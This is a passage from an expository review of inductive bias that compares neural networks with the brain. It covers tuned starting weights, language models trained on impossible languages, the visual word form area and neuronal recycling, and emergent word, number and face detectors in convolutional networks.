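These percentages come from the test that Kim and colleagues criticised. Later training may also undo a learned preference for shape, as it did in Park and colleagues' experiment.

Architecture still influences which features a network learns. In another experiment, Teney and colleagues placed handwritten digits beside a band of colour, so that either one predicted the label. Networks whose design favoured the simplest functions relied on the colour. Networks that favoured moderately complex functions learned the digit best, and those that favoured still more complex functions learned it less well.

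### Tuned starting weights

Starting weights can carry a bias too, if an experimenter tunes them instead of drawing them at random. The method, called meta-learning, works as follows:

1. Train the network briefly on a small task, beginning from the current starting weights.
2. Measure its error on new examples of that task.
3. Adjust the starting weights so that this error would have been lower.
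4. Repeat with thousands of other tasks.

Tuning a network's starting weights on one kind of task can help it learn new tasks of that kind very quickly, without changing its architecture. McCoy, Grant and colleagues found in 2020 that a network with tuned starting weights could learn a new linguistic rule from 100 examples. The same architecture needed about 20,000 when it started from random weights.

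Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, asked whether tuning could also make different architectures behave alike. They tuned 430 models of four types: convolutional networks, transformers, fully connected networks (in which every unit receives signals from the whole previous layer), and LSTMs (a kind of recurrent network).

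One task was to learn a rule, such as "red and not striped", that applied to 16 simple objects. Starting from random weights, networks trained on pictures of five labelled objects had accuracies of 64% to 72% after 200 training steps. Starting from tuned weights, they had accuracies of 82% to 86% after a single step.

The differences were larger in a harder task with handwritten characters. The networks saw five examples of each of 20 characters and then had to identify new examples of them, so guessing would be right 5% of the time. The table shows their accuracy on alphabets not used in the tuning.

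| Architecture | Random start | Tuned on all 30 training alphabets | Tuned on 12 ancient alphabets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 74% | 95% | 90% |
| Transformer | 12% | 90% | 55% |
| Fully connected | 29% | 75% | 60% |
| LSTM | 8% | 26% | 11% |

Starting from random weights, the transformer was far behind the convolutional network. Tuning on all the alphabets nearly closed the gap, so most of the gap did not reflect a limit on what a transformer can learn from a few examples. But the gap widened again when the tuning tasks were less like the test, and the LSTM stayed far behind throughout. A third task involved remainders after division. Bencomo and colleagues tuned the networks on divisors up to 20 and tested them on divisors from 21 to 40, and all the architectures failed badly.

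They conclude that architecture is a weak constraint compared with starting weights, except where a network has to generalise far beyond its earlier tasks. Their method also tunes the size and direction of each weight's first adjustment, so the starting weights alone do not explain the results. The tuned bias comes from data, namely the thousands of tasks used for tuning.

### Convolution learned from data

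A fully connected network can learn some of the structure that engineers build into convolutional networks, such as small detectors repeated across the picture. Some setting of its weights would produce these detectors, though its design doesn't require them.

Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, trained a fully connected network with one layer of 100 internal units to tell coarse patterns from fine ones. The patterns were irregular patches with sharp edges, in artificial images of 28 by 28 pixels. The network classified more than 98% of the images correctly, and about half of its units became local detectors, with large weights only in one small region. In similar networks, the detectors together covered the whole image and closely resembled those of a convolutional network trained on the same task.

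As a control, Ingrosso and Goldt made blurrier images with the same average brightness and the same correlations between pairs of pixels, but without the sharp edges. The network was almost as accurate on these images but developed no local detectors. Since the architecture was the same, the local detectors must have come from relations among three or more pixels, which natural images also contain.

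The network needed a great deal of data to develop this structure. In the first experiment it received new images at every step, and one of the later experiments used 40 million images of only 400 pixels each. Ingrosso and Goldt note that on ordinary image tasks, fully connected networks had not developed the structure without special measures and had performed significantly worse than convolutional networks, which have it built in and don't need to learn it. The results on handwritten characters from random starting weights agree with this.

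### Languages that people could not learn

Language may be a case where architecture matters more. Many linguists hold that people are born with biases that prevent them from learning some conceivable languages, such as one whose grammar depends on counting words instead of on how words group into phrases. Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull argued in 2023 that language models cannot distinguish possible from impossible languages, and so reveal nothing about human language.

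Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They altered English text in systematic ways and trained the small version of GPT-2 from scratch on each result, with five random seeds. In some languages, they shuffled the words of each sentence, either at random or in a fixed order for each sentence length. In others, they reversed all or part of the sentence. In the counting languages, they moved the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural to four words, or four tokens, after the verb.

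They measured learning by perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Ordinary English gave lower perplexity than the shuffled versions throughout training, and random shuffling gave the highest. The differences for reversed and counting languages were small. The models learned the counting rules but predicted the marker less reliably than when it directly followed the verb.

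Part of this result would hold for any learner, whatever its bias. Ten different words have about 3.6 million possible orders, so shuffling them at random can add as much as 22 bits of unpredictable information per sentence. A fixed shuffle or a full reversal adds none, because anyone who knows the rule can recover the original sentence. An ideal predictor would therefore reach the same perplexity on these versions as on English, and any remaining gap reflects the learner's bias or a shortage of data.

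*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with GPT-2 and several larger models. The table shows how much higher the perplexity was for each altered language than for its ordinary counterpart. GPT-2 has just over a hundred million weights, while the Qwen2.5 models have half a billion and 14 billion.

| Alteration | GPT-2 | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
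|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 84% | 34% | 39% |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58% | 22% | 17% |
| Marker four words after the verb | 33% | 2% | 1% |
| Part of the sentence reversed | 10% | 5% | 3% |

Fully reversing the sentences raised GPT-2's perplexity by only 1%. This fits Kallini and colleagues' suggestion that the model is biased towards information locality, where words that help predict each other tend to be close together. Reversal keeps neighbouring words next to each other, while a fixed shuffle scatters them. Kallini and colleagues attribute this bias to the next-token prediction objective, and obtained similar results after removing the component that encodes each token's position.

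The larger models had smaller gaps, but the Qwen2.5 models had also already trained on 18 trillion tokens, compared with a few billion at most for GPT-2. Among the Qwen2.5 models, which all had the same amount of earlier training, the gap for fixed shuffles stayed at about 22% from half a billion to 7 billion weights and fell only at 14 billion. Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on meaning and less on grammar, but the Qwen2.5 models' earlier training on real languages could also explain much of their improvement over GPT-2.

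Tests in more languages have produced conflicting results. Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, trained GPT-2 on 12 languages with matching content. In 11 of them, the real language had lower average perplexity than all its altered versions throughout training. In Italian, swapping neighbouring words made no significant difference. But perplexity did not separate real languages as a group from impossible ones. Russian, Turkish and Arabic, for example, had higher perplexity than English with its words shuffled in groups of three.

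In *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025) found no overall preference for real languages. They compared nine real languages with six alterations of each, and the real language was easier to learn in only 28 of the 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. The choice of alterations explains some of the disagreement. Swapping neighbouring words made learning harder in eight of the nine languages, whereas full reversal, or exchanging just the first and third words, did so in only two. Ziv and colleagues also split the text into tokens differently and used different training settings, which they acknowledge could have changed the results.

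*Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that the languages models find difficult are just more complex or random, and that if models easily learn any impossible language, this counts against them as an account of human learning. But people might be able to learn such languages too. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply by researchers who worked on the original experiment, cites a 2003 study in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as real Italian. The reply concludes that the biases needed for learning language can be softer and less specific to language than many linguists had assumed.

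Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, tested the role of the transformer architecture by training LSTMs on the same languages as GPT-2. GPT-2's final error was up to 2.25 times as high on reversed sentences as on ordinary ones, while the LSTMs showed minimal differences. One would expect this pattern if architecture mattered, but Wang and Ma trained only one model per condition. The large effect they found for reversal also conflicts with the 1% difference in perplexity that Jia and colleagues found.

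The order of the training data can also change these preferences. *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?* (2026) found that presenting sentences in order of length changed which word orders the models learned easily, and that these preferences were then further from the orders common in human languages. *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) proposes varying architectures, datasets and objectives to find designs that better separate possible from impossible languages. So far, the GPT-2 experiments provide good evidence that some reversible scrambles are harder to learn than English, but only weak evidence that the transformer architecture is the reason.

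## How the brain reuses visual circuits for reading

Reading lets researchers ask similar questions about people. Writing is a little over 5,000 years old, and until the last century only a small fraction of people could read, so the brain can't have evolved a mechanism for it. Yet when literate adults read, a small region on the underside of the brain's left hemisphere responds to the words, and it is in almost the same place in everyone. Neuroscientists call it the **visual word form area**.

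Adults who suffer damage there often develop pure alexia. They can still speak, understand speech and write, but can no longer recognise a written word at a glance. Dehaene and Cohen, in *The unique role of the visual word form area in reading* (2011), describe patients who cannot name a single letter but easily recognise faces, objects and even Arabic numerals. In another case, after surgeons removed a tiny piece of tissue near the region, the patient read letter by letter and needed more time for longer words, and scans no longer showed the usual response to words.

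### The neuronal recycling hypothesis

In 2007, Dehaene and Cohen explained this reuse with **neuronal recycling**, the hypothesis that new cultural skills take over brain circuits that evolved for similar older functions. According to this hypothesis, a child's visual cortex, the part of the brain's outer layer that processes vision, is already highly organised before school. Genes influence its cell types and connections, and years of looking at objects have tuned it further. The hypothesis requires no special kind of learning, but learning can alter this organisation only within limits. A new skill therefore has to use a region that already does something similar, has suitable connections and can still change. The region keeps some of its old functions.

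Dehaene and Cohen predict that reading comes to occupy much the same part of the brain in all readers, and that scripts have evolved towards shapes this part learns easily. Their most disputed prediction is that written words compete for space with older visual categories, especially faces.

All this describes an inductive bias, which makes some scripts easier to learn than others. Dehaene has also put the idea more strongly, arguing in the Scientific American interview *Your Brain on Books* that the brain "places strong limits on the range of possible cultural forms". If he means a hard limit, the claim needs evidence that people cannot learn some scripts at all.

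### Why reading settles where it does

Brain scans place the visual word form area within a few millimetres of the same spot on the left side of the brain whether people read an alphabet, Japanese syllable signs (kana) or Chinese characters. The right side varies more. In *Beyond the Visual Word Form Area*, Dębska, Wójcik and colleagues (2023) report that the matching region there responds more in readers of Chinese and similar scripts than in readers of alphabets.

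Dehaene and Cohen attribute the site's location to three biases that coincide there. The first is a preference for fine detail at the centre of gaze, which readers need to tell small letters apart. People also need it to recognise faces, which may be why words and faces activate neighbouring regions.

The second is sensitivity to line junctions, the places where edges meet in shapes like T, L and Y. Junctions look much the same from different angles, and they carry information about how objects are arranged. A T, for example, often forms where one surface partly hides another. When experimenters deleted the junctions from pictures and from words, people had trouble recognising both. The word form area overlaps with a part of the visual cortex that is especially sensitive to junctions.

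The third bias comes from connections to the areas that process speech, which already respond to language in three-month-old babies. Most people process language mainly on the left. *Individual variation in the functional lateralization of human ventral temporal cortex* (Blauch, Plaut and colleagues, 2025) notes that in people who process it mainly on the right, the word form area tends to be on the right too. Experiments with unfamiliar scripts also support the role of speech. Adults who attended to the links between letters and sounds showed a change at the left-hand site, while those who only looked at the new letters did not.

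Of the three, the connections to speech areas have the best evidence. The same region responds when blind people read Braille, so reading can develop there without central vision or the sight of line junctions. Hannagan, Amedi and colleagues conclude in *Origins of the specialization for letters and numbers in ventral occipitotemporal cortex* (2015) that visual constraints cannot explain the site, and they propose a bias in the region's connections instead. A learned skill can therefore end up in a predictable place even though no gene specifies that skill, which also matters for arguments about innate values.

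### What learning to read changes

*How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language* (Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues, 2010) reports brain scans of six groups of adults. Some had never learned to read, some had learned as adults, and some had learned as children. The word form area hardly responded to text in the illiterate adults. Its response to strings of letters rose with reading speed and accounted for about half of the variation in speed between people. The late learners also showed the response, so it does not depend on learning to read in childhood.

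Children can begin to develop this response quickly. In one experiment, kindergarteners played a computer game for about 3.6 hours over eight weeks that taught them which letters go with which sounds. Afterwards the region responded more to letters than to letter-like shapes.

In skilled readers, the region has adapted to the conventions of their script. It treats "RAGE" and "rage" as the same word, although only convention connects the shapes of the capital and small letters. It also responds more strongly to letter pairs that are common in the reader's language.

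Learning to read even seems to reverse an older bias toward treating mirror images as equivalent. This bias helps people recognize objects, since a cup is the same cup whether its handle points left or right, but readers have to distinguish "b" from "d". *The impact of learning to read on visual processing*, a journal editorial, reports that people originally see such pairs as equivalent. Researchers can test for this with brain scans because a region responds less to the second of two images if it treats them as the same. In people who can read, the word form area responds less to a picture that follows its own mirror image, but it shows no such reduction for a mirrored word. Dehaene and Cohen infer that readers have unlearned the equivalence for words while keeping it for pictures and faces. The inference is plausible, although the scans compared words with pictures only in people who could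 already read, not in people as they learned.

### The shapes of letters

The hypothesis also predicts that scripts have adapted to the brain. A 2006 comparison by Mark Changizi and colleagues found that the world's writing systems draw on the same set of line junctions. Scripts and natural scenes share the same common junctions and the same rare ones. If the visual cortex has become good at detecting the junctions common in natural scenes, scripts that use them should be easier to read.

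Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, add that scripts tend to move from pictures towards abstract shapes, as Egyptian writing did from hieroglyphs to the later demotic script. They suggest that pictures of faces or tools would have to compete for regions already committed to those categories. But abstract shapes are also faster to write than pictures, which would push scripts in the same direction. The match in junctions is more specific and so is better evidence, though it is still a correlation.

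### Letter strings and untrained monkeys

If reading recycles older circuits, those circuits should already carry much of the information that reading needs. Rajalingham, Kar and colleagues (2020), in *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing*, tested this in four rhesus macaques with no training on letters. They recorded from 510 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the pathway that monkeys use to recognise objects, and from 277 sites in V4, which supplies most of its input. Letters and four-letter strings flashed on a screen, and the monkeys earned rewards just for looking at its centre.

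The researchers then tested whether a weighted sum of the recorded activity, the same kind of sum that the one-unit network computes from colour and shape, could separate 308 English words from 308 nonsense strings. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. They set the weights using 90% of the strings and tested them on the rest. They compared the results with those of six baboons that had learned, in an earlier experiment, to sort words from nonsense strings, including strings they had never seen.

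| | Accuracy | Match with the baboons' pattern of errors (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Inferior temporal cortex | 76% | 0.64 |
| V4 | 57% | 0.11 |
| Typical baboon | 72% | 0.67 (with the other baboons) |

About 250 sites in the inferior temporal cortex were enough to match the typical baboon, so the smaller number of V4 sites does not explain the gap. The same recordings also made it possible to identify single letters and letter pairs in different sizes and in upper or lower case. Half of the 30 tests needed at most 48 training examples.

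Only about 10% of individual sites distinguished words from nonsense even weakly, and none did so strongly. These sites didn't cluster together, so the monkeys had nothing like a word form area. There was also modest evidence of the mirror-image bias. Two letters produced more similar activity when one resembled the other flipped left to right than when it resembled the other flipped upside down.

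Rajalingham and colleagues set the weights themselves, using the correct answers, and the monkeys did nothing with the information. The monkeys had a representation from which a later stage could learn the concept of an English word with few examples, but by the definition used earlier, they did not have the concept itself. The task also covers only spelling patterns, while reading requires sounds and meanings too. Within those limits, the experiment is good evidence that circuits for recognising objects make letter strings easy to learn.

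### Is the region specialised for words?

In 2003 Cathy Price and Joseph Devlin called the visual word form area a myth. They pointed out that the region also responds when people name objects and colours, read Braille or process spoken words. They argued that it handles many kinds of input and exchanges signals with language areas, and that its neurons are not tuned specifically to letters.

Dehaene and Cohen agree that the region responds to more than words, but they argue that overlapping responses do not show that the same neurons are involved. Each point in a brain scan pools the activity of many neurons, and averaging across people lowers the resolution further. Line drawings also tend to contain many more junctions than words do. When experimenters matched drawings and words for total line length and number of line endings, the region responded more to words.

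The region also responds when people have to decide whether a sound they hear is a real word, but only in people who can read, and it does not respond when the same people simply listen to sentences. Dehaene and Cohen take this to mean that readers call up a word's spelling when a task is difficult. It is also hard to explain by feedback from language areas why, when the adults of varying literacy just looked at strings of letters, the word form area was the only region whose response increased with literacy.

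Dȩbska and colleagues find this account too narrow. They cite an experiment in which the region responded more to pictures of landmarks that stand for something, such as the Eiffel Tower for Paris, than to pictures of unknown tall buildings, although the pictures contained no spelling. They conclude that the region connects language with abstract forms that carry meaning, whichever sense people use to perceive them.

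Much of this dispute is about what "specialised" means. If it means responding only to words, Price and Devlin are right that the region is not specialised, and the Braille results make "visual" a questionable label too. The recycling hypothesis requires only that the region acquire abilities specific to reading, and predicts that it will also keep responding to objects. The responses to letter pairs and to capitals, together with the cases of pure alexia, suggest that the region does acquire such abilities.

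### Do words take over from faces?

In the study of literate and illiterate adults, better readers had a slightly weaker response to faces in the word form area and a stronger one on the right side of the brain. This suggested that learning to read had displaced some face processing to the right side. But the study compared different people, so it could not show what the region had responded to before they learned to read.

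Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues scanned ten six-year-olds six times each during their first year of school, and eight of them again a year later. The children watched for the cartoon character Waldo while words, numbers, tools, houses, faces and bodies appeared on a screen. A response specific to words emerged in the same place as in adults within two to four months of starting school. It was clear in eight children and weaker in the other two.

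In the earlier scans, the same spots had responded somewhat to tools and bodies, and hardly at all to houses and faces. They kept their response to tools after they began responding to words. The face regions did not shrink or move.

The researchers, including Dehaene, revised the hypothesis based on this evidence. The new version proposes that responses to words develop in patches that don't yet respond strongly to any other category, and then prevent responses to faces from spreading there as the child grows up. In someone who never learns to read, the same patches gradually come to respond to faces and objects. This would explain why literate adults respond less to faces there, even though words never displaced an existing response to faces. The adult study is consistent with this account, because literacy made no difference at the centre of the left face region but did make a difference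 8 to 12 millimetres away.

Another study that followed schoolchildren did find that words displaced another category, limbs. As Blauch and colleagues summarise it, words took over areas that had weakly preferred limbs, along with others that had no preference, and the response to limbs declined as the children grew. The 2018 study could not have detected this because it had no separate category for limbs.

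Reading may not be the only cause of the decline. *Limb-selective regions in the lateral temporal lobe shrink from childhood to adulthood* (2026) reports a similar loss in a second part of the brain, on both sides but more on the left. Children look more at hands and adults look more at text. This change may account for part of the loss, but it does not readily explain why the left side loses more.

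In all these studies, researchers observed children or adults whose schooling they did not control. In *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex*, Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues (2024) instead randomly assigned 48 children aged about five to one of two summer courses, each with 30 hours of teaching over two weeks. One course taught letters and their sounds, and the other taught spoken vocabulary and grammar without any text. Before and after the courses, the researchers measured the magnetic fields produced by the children's brain activity as they looked at words, faces and cars.

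At the start, the site of the future word form area responded about equally to words, faces and cars. The two courses, one on letters and one on spoken language, then had different effects on the response to words relative to cars, which shows that teaching caused a change. Their effects on the response to words relative to faces did not differ significantly. Most of the difference relative to cars came from a weaker response to words in the children who had studied spoken language, which no theory had predicted. The response to words rose only slightly in the children who had studied letters, and the rise was not statistically significant.

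If words were taking space from faces, children with larger gains in their response to words should have lost more of their response to faces. In the group that studied letters, the two changes were instead positively correlated (+0.48). But Yeatman and colleagues point out that children who were more alert in the second session would have responded more to everything. The method also blurs neighbouring regions together, and two weeks were not enough to produce a preference for words. The experiment is therefore evidence against an immediate trade-off but, as its authors acknowledge, provides little evidence about what happens over years.

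Comparisons among adults give mixed evidence on whether words push face processing toward the right hemisphere. If they do, people whose responses to words lean furthest left should have responses to faces that lean furthest right. Blauch and colleagues found no such relationship. They did find one between tools and faces, and suggest that faces lean right partly because the region that responds to them is linked to areas that process social information. *N170 Changes Show Identifiable Chinese Characters Compete Primarily with Faces*, however, reports signs of competition between characters and faces in the brain's electrical responses. Studies of brain injury suggest that face and word recognition are at least partly independent. According to *Face and Word Recognition Can Be Selectively Affected by Brain Injury*, some people lose the ability to recognise faces but can still read. The evidence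 that people can lose the ability to read but still recognise faces is weaker.

Even if words compete with faces for space in the brain, readers need not be worse at recognising faces. A study of 97 adults who differed in literacy found no such impairment, and Yeatman and colleagues report that literacy was associated with better recognition of faces and objects.

The original idea that words take over cortex from faces now looks wrong, at least for the first years of reading. Learning to read may instead stop face-responsive cortex from growing, but this is harder to test because it requires knowing how much that cortex would have grown over many years if the child had not learned to read. The best current evidence that reading takes over cortex with an earlier preference comes from areas that once preferred limbs.

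### Are any scripts unlearnable?

None of these studies has found a script that people cannot learn. Such a script would never have spread, but one that was merely hard to learn might have died out too. The features that surviving scripts share therefore can't show whether the alternatives were impossible to learn or just harder.

A better test is to teach people a deliberately awkward script. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues describe an experiment in which adults learned to read letters made of human faces. The adults learned them less efficiently than another group learned Korean letters, but their success suggests that the brain's existing specializations don't rule out such a script. Their brains responded to the face letters in the left hemisphere, as with ordinary print, and only slightly away from the usual site.

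Age also affects how easily the brain learns. Dehaene-Lambertz and colleagues mention an illiterate adult who learned to read over two years. The adult's word form area emerged slowly over several months, whereas the six-year-olds' appeared abruptly. The researchers also cite an experiment in which young and adult monkeys both learned to recognise letters and numerals, but only the young ones developed a response in the inferior temporal cortex specific to such symbols.

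Damage in childhood provides the most direct evidence on whether reading requires the left-hand site. Dehaene and Cohen cite a 2004 report on learning to read without a left occipital lobe, the rear part of the brain that includes much of the visual cortex. In such a case, the mirror-image region on the right can take over. So the brain strongly favors the usual site for reading, but can use another after early damage. In adults, the damage that causes pure alexia does much more lasting harm to fluent reading.

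This does not mean that any part of the brain could learn to read. *Against cortical reorganisation* questions the idea that healthy tissue takes on a new function after injury, and attributes it partly to how researchers map the brain. The right-hand region may not have needed a new function, because it responds to print in ordinary readers, particularly readers of Chinese, and probably shares most of the left region's visual abilities. Its takeover may just mean that the brain has a second circuit with similar biases. A child who had lost both regions and still learned to read fluently would be stronger evidence of flexibility.

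The human evidence also doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. By the time children start school, their visual cortex reflects both its original connections and six years of seeing. In a network, the original connections would correspond to the architecture, and the effects of seeing to weights left by earlier training. The experiments with tuned starting weights showed that such weights can produce a strong bias on their own. The Braille results suggest that the location of the reading area depends mainly on connections, but the preference for line junctions could easily have come from looking at objects. Researchers can't separate these influences by changing children's brain connections or early visual experience, but they can vary both the architecture and the earlier training of artificial networks that they retrain to read.

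## Reading, number and face detectors in artificial networks

In *Cracking the neural code for word recognition in convolutional neural networks*, Agrawal and Dehaene (2024) trained networks first on objects and then on written words, the order in which children learn them.

### Teaching an image network to read

Their architecture was CORnet-Z, a convolutional network whose layers loosely match successive stages of the visual cortex and share their names: V1, V2, V4 and IT (inferior temporal cortex). A final step averages the activity in IT over the whole picture, which leaves 512 units. Training had two stages:

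1. Five copies of the network learned to sort 1.3 million photographs into 1,000 classes.
2. Each copy gained 1,000 new outputs for words. Training then adjusted all the weights, using the photographs together with 1.3 million pictures of 1,000 words in varying positions, sizes and fonts.

Agrawal and Dehaene repeated the second stage for French, English, Chinese, Telugu, Malayalam and two bilingual combinations, which gave 35 "literate" networks. "Illiterate" comparison networks were trained for the same time on photographs alone. The literate networks identified 87.5% to 95.5% of words in fonts they had never seen, and their accuracy on photographs hardly changed (36.4%, down from 36.8%).

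A unit counted as word-selective if its response to words exceeded its responses to faces, houses, bodies and tools by at least three standard deviations. The illiterate networks had an average of 4.2 such units in the final layer, and the literate ones had between 40 and 100.

To find out what these units detected, Agrawal and Dehaene described each French word as a list of 208 zeros and ones, one for every combination of 26 letters and eight positions. They looked for the weighted sum of this list that best predicted each unit's activity. Some units responded to a letter anywhere in the word, but most responded to one or a few letters in a particular position, such as first or second from last. The units encoded position most precisely near the ends of a word, where people also notice changes most easily.

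This code is surprising because averaging over the whole picture normally discards position. The network still has to tell FORM from FROM. To see how, Agrawal and Dehaene placed a unit's preferred letter among letters it ignored, as in "xoxx", and varied the letter's position in the string and the string's position in the picture. The table shows how many word-selective units in each layer responded to the letter at a fixed place in the picture, and how many responded to it at a particular position in the word.

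| Layer | Place in the picture | Position in the word |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 100% | 0% |
| V2 | 46.5% | 7.8% |
| V4 | 56% | 11.8% |
| IT | 20.8% | 37.3% |
| Final layer | 3.4% | 83.1% |

The next test put gaps between the letters, as in "x o x". Units in V2 and V4 that had seemed to detect a first letter now also responded to a middle letter if a gap came before it. They were detecting a letter next to a blank space, which Agrawal and Dehaene call a space bigram. Units in IT still responded according to the letter's actual position in the word.

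The connections between layers show how IT units detect a letter at a particular position in a word. One IT unit that responded to an initial G received input from V4 units that detected G in any position, and from others that detected round letters, including G and O, to the right of a space. Units that detected the edges of words inhibited the units for middle letters.

Agrawal and Dehaene note that convolution and pooling easily explain units that respond to a letter wherever it appears. But the design doesn't require the network to use spaces. Detectors wide enough to cover two letters could have coded the letters' order directly ("O before R"), as an older theory of reading proposed.

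The networks had many more units for the script they had learned than for other scripts. The English networks had more units that responded to Malayalam than to Chinese, presumably because English and Malayalam both have rounded symbols. In networks that learned English and French, which share an alphabet, almost all the word-selective units responded to both languages. In networks that learned English and Chinese, 84% of the English units responded to Chinese and 75% of the Chinese units responded to English.

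Agrawal and Dehaene worked out the code only for French. They predict that networks trained on Chinese will have more units for groups of strokes and fewer for spaces, and that some units will code vertical position within a character. If they are right, the same architecture would learn different codes because the scripts differ.

Hannagan, Agrawal, Cohen and Dehaene tested the effect of connections in an earlier study, which the French research organisation CEA summarises in *Minimal computational models accounting for emergence of a specific region* (2021). They trained convolutional networks on pictures and then on 1,000 words. In one version, all the units in a late layer connected to all the outputs. In the other, only some of them connected to the word outputs, much as the visual word form area has favourable connections to speech areas. The second version reproduced the properties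 of the human region particularly well, and disabling its word units impaired only reading. The design determined which units could specialise in words, but they learned what to detect through training.

### Number detectors in untrained networks

All these networks could recognise objects before they learned to read. Other researchers have looked for specialised units in untrained networks.

In 2019, Nasr and colleagues reported that 9.6% of units in one layer of an object-recognition network responded most strongly to a particular number of dots. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (2020), Jang, Kim and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, and still found units tuned to number. Gwangsu Kim led a fuller study that appeared in 2021. These results suggest that an architecture with random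 weights already has some sensitivity to number.

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, objected that Nasr and colleagues had used too few pictures, only seven for each combination of number and display style (16 numbers and three styles). Nasr and colleagues had called a unit number-selective if the number of dots significantly affected its response and the style did not. When Zhang and Wu used 20 pictures per combination, only about 2% of units met this criterion, and with 80 pictures none did. In an untrained network, 12.8% met it at first, and this share also fell rapidly as they added pictures.

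Zhang and Wu attribute the original result to testing tens of thousands of units with so few pictures. Chance alone seems unlikely to explain it, because a 1% significance threshold should let through only about 1% of units. More likely, the test with few pictures missed small effects of dot size or density, and the test with more pictures detected them and excluded the units. The units may therefore carry real information about number, mixed with information about how the dots look.

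Simple visual cues can account for much of a network's ability to tell numbers apart. For example, more dots usually have a longer total outline. In *Visual sense of number vs. sense of magnitude in humans and machines*, this total perimeter influenced both people and networks more than any other cue except number, especially at the start of learning. *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* reports that networks with only basic filters for fine detail were already very good at telling numbers apart. In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, the units of an untrained network tended to respond most strongly to the smallest or largest numbers, as one would expect if their activity rose or fell with the amount of something in the picture.

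Number-selective units may also be the wrong thing to look for. Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025), in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, used pictures of everyday objects instead of dots. Only 0.39% of units in their object-trained network passed the test for number selectivity, and the network judged number poorly. A network they trained on number did much better, even on unfamiliar objects, but only 0.05% of its units passed. Its knowledge of number must have been spread across many units. Brandes and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Chapalain, Thirion and Eger, in which units chosen for their responses to dots were no better than chance at identifying number in realistic pictures.

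Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, measured what training adds. They trained a simple classifier on AlexNet's activity to pick which of two pictures had more dots. The classifier was right 84.5% of the time when AlexNet had random weights and 85.4% when AlexNet had been trained on photographs, so the untrained network seemed almost as good.

The two networks performed differently on a harder task, in which the classifier had to pick the picture with the larger proportion of white dots when the other picture had more white dots in total. For example, four white dots out of six is a larger proportion than six out of twelve. Accuracy was 49.9% with random weights, which is chance, and 60.6% with trained weights. Young children also perform near chance when number and proportion conflict, and improve as they get older.

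Cho and colleagues then compared trained and untrained versions of 12 networks, including convolutional networks and transformers. In all 12, training made the patterns of activity for number and proportion more distinct from each other, although none of the networks had learned to count. Training on artificial images, or on photographs without labels, also separated the two quantities. A classifier can estimate number from an untrained network, but the network has no usable concept of proportion separate from number.

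### Face detectors in untrained networks

In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) found that AlexNet's last convolutional layer, with random weights, had an average of about 250 face-selective units out of 43,264. That is 0.6% of the layer, several times the 0.1% expected by chance at their significance threshold of 0.001. The units also responded to new faces. They responded no more to scrambled faces than to other objects, so they were sensitive to the arrangement of a face's parts as well as to the parts themselves.

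A classifier could detect faces from the activity of 465 face-selective units almost as well as from the whole layer. It could also do so using only units that preferred other objects, so the face-selective units were sufficient but not necessary for the task.

Besides faces, 39 of 1,000 object classes had selective units. The classes with the most selective units tended to be objects with simple shapes, such as the gazania, a daisy-like flower. Random weights therefore seem to favour some visual categories over others, much as they favour simple functions.

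Training could strengthen or weaken the preference for faces. When Baek and colleagues trained the network on photographs with recognisable faces removed, its units became less face-selective and it became worse at detecting faces. Training on photographs with extra faces made the units more selective and improved detection, even though fewer units passed the test. This fits an experiment they cite, in which monkeys raised without seeing faces did not develop normal face areas. But they also cite evidence of face areas in people blind from birth, which visual experience cannot explain.

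### Specialised units from general visual learning

A network can also develop units for faces or words when its training objective doesn't refer to either. In *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) trained AlexNet on unlabeled photographs. Their method rewards a network for producing similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture, and for keeping the different parts of its output independent. This separates the outputs for different pictures, which is the aim of contrastive learning.

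In Prince and colleagues' study, the network developed separate groups of units for faces, bodies, scenes and written words. In one late layer, 35.7% of units preferred one of these categories, compared with 14.6% in an untrained network. The untrained units' preferences were also much weaker and did not hold for a second set of pictures. This conflicts with the finding that face-selective units in random networks respond to new faces. The second set also included a wider range of other objects, which may have made it a harder test.

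Prince and colleagues next set these units' activity to zero to test whether the trained network used them. They measured how often the correct class was among a classifier's five best guesses. Without the face units, this fell by 53 percentage points for the ten most affected classes, which were mainly dog breeds and objects often photographed with people, such as seat belts. Disabling the scene units had almost no effect on the same classes. This is better evidence than selectivity alone under the stricter definitions of representation, which require that the network use the units.

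Disabling the word units made the network worse at recognising padlocks, book covers and several kinds of insect. Prince and colleagues suggest that early experience with thin-lined objects such as insects might prepare a visual system for letters. This is close to the recycling hypothesis, but they also offer a more mundane explanation, that the training photographs contained little text.

### Removing the preferred category

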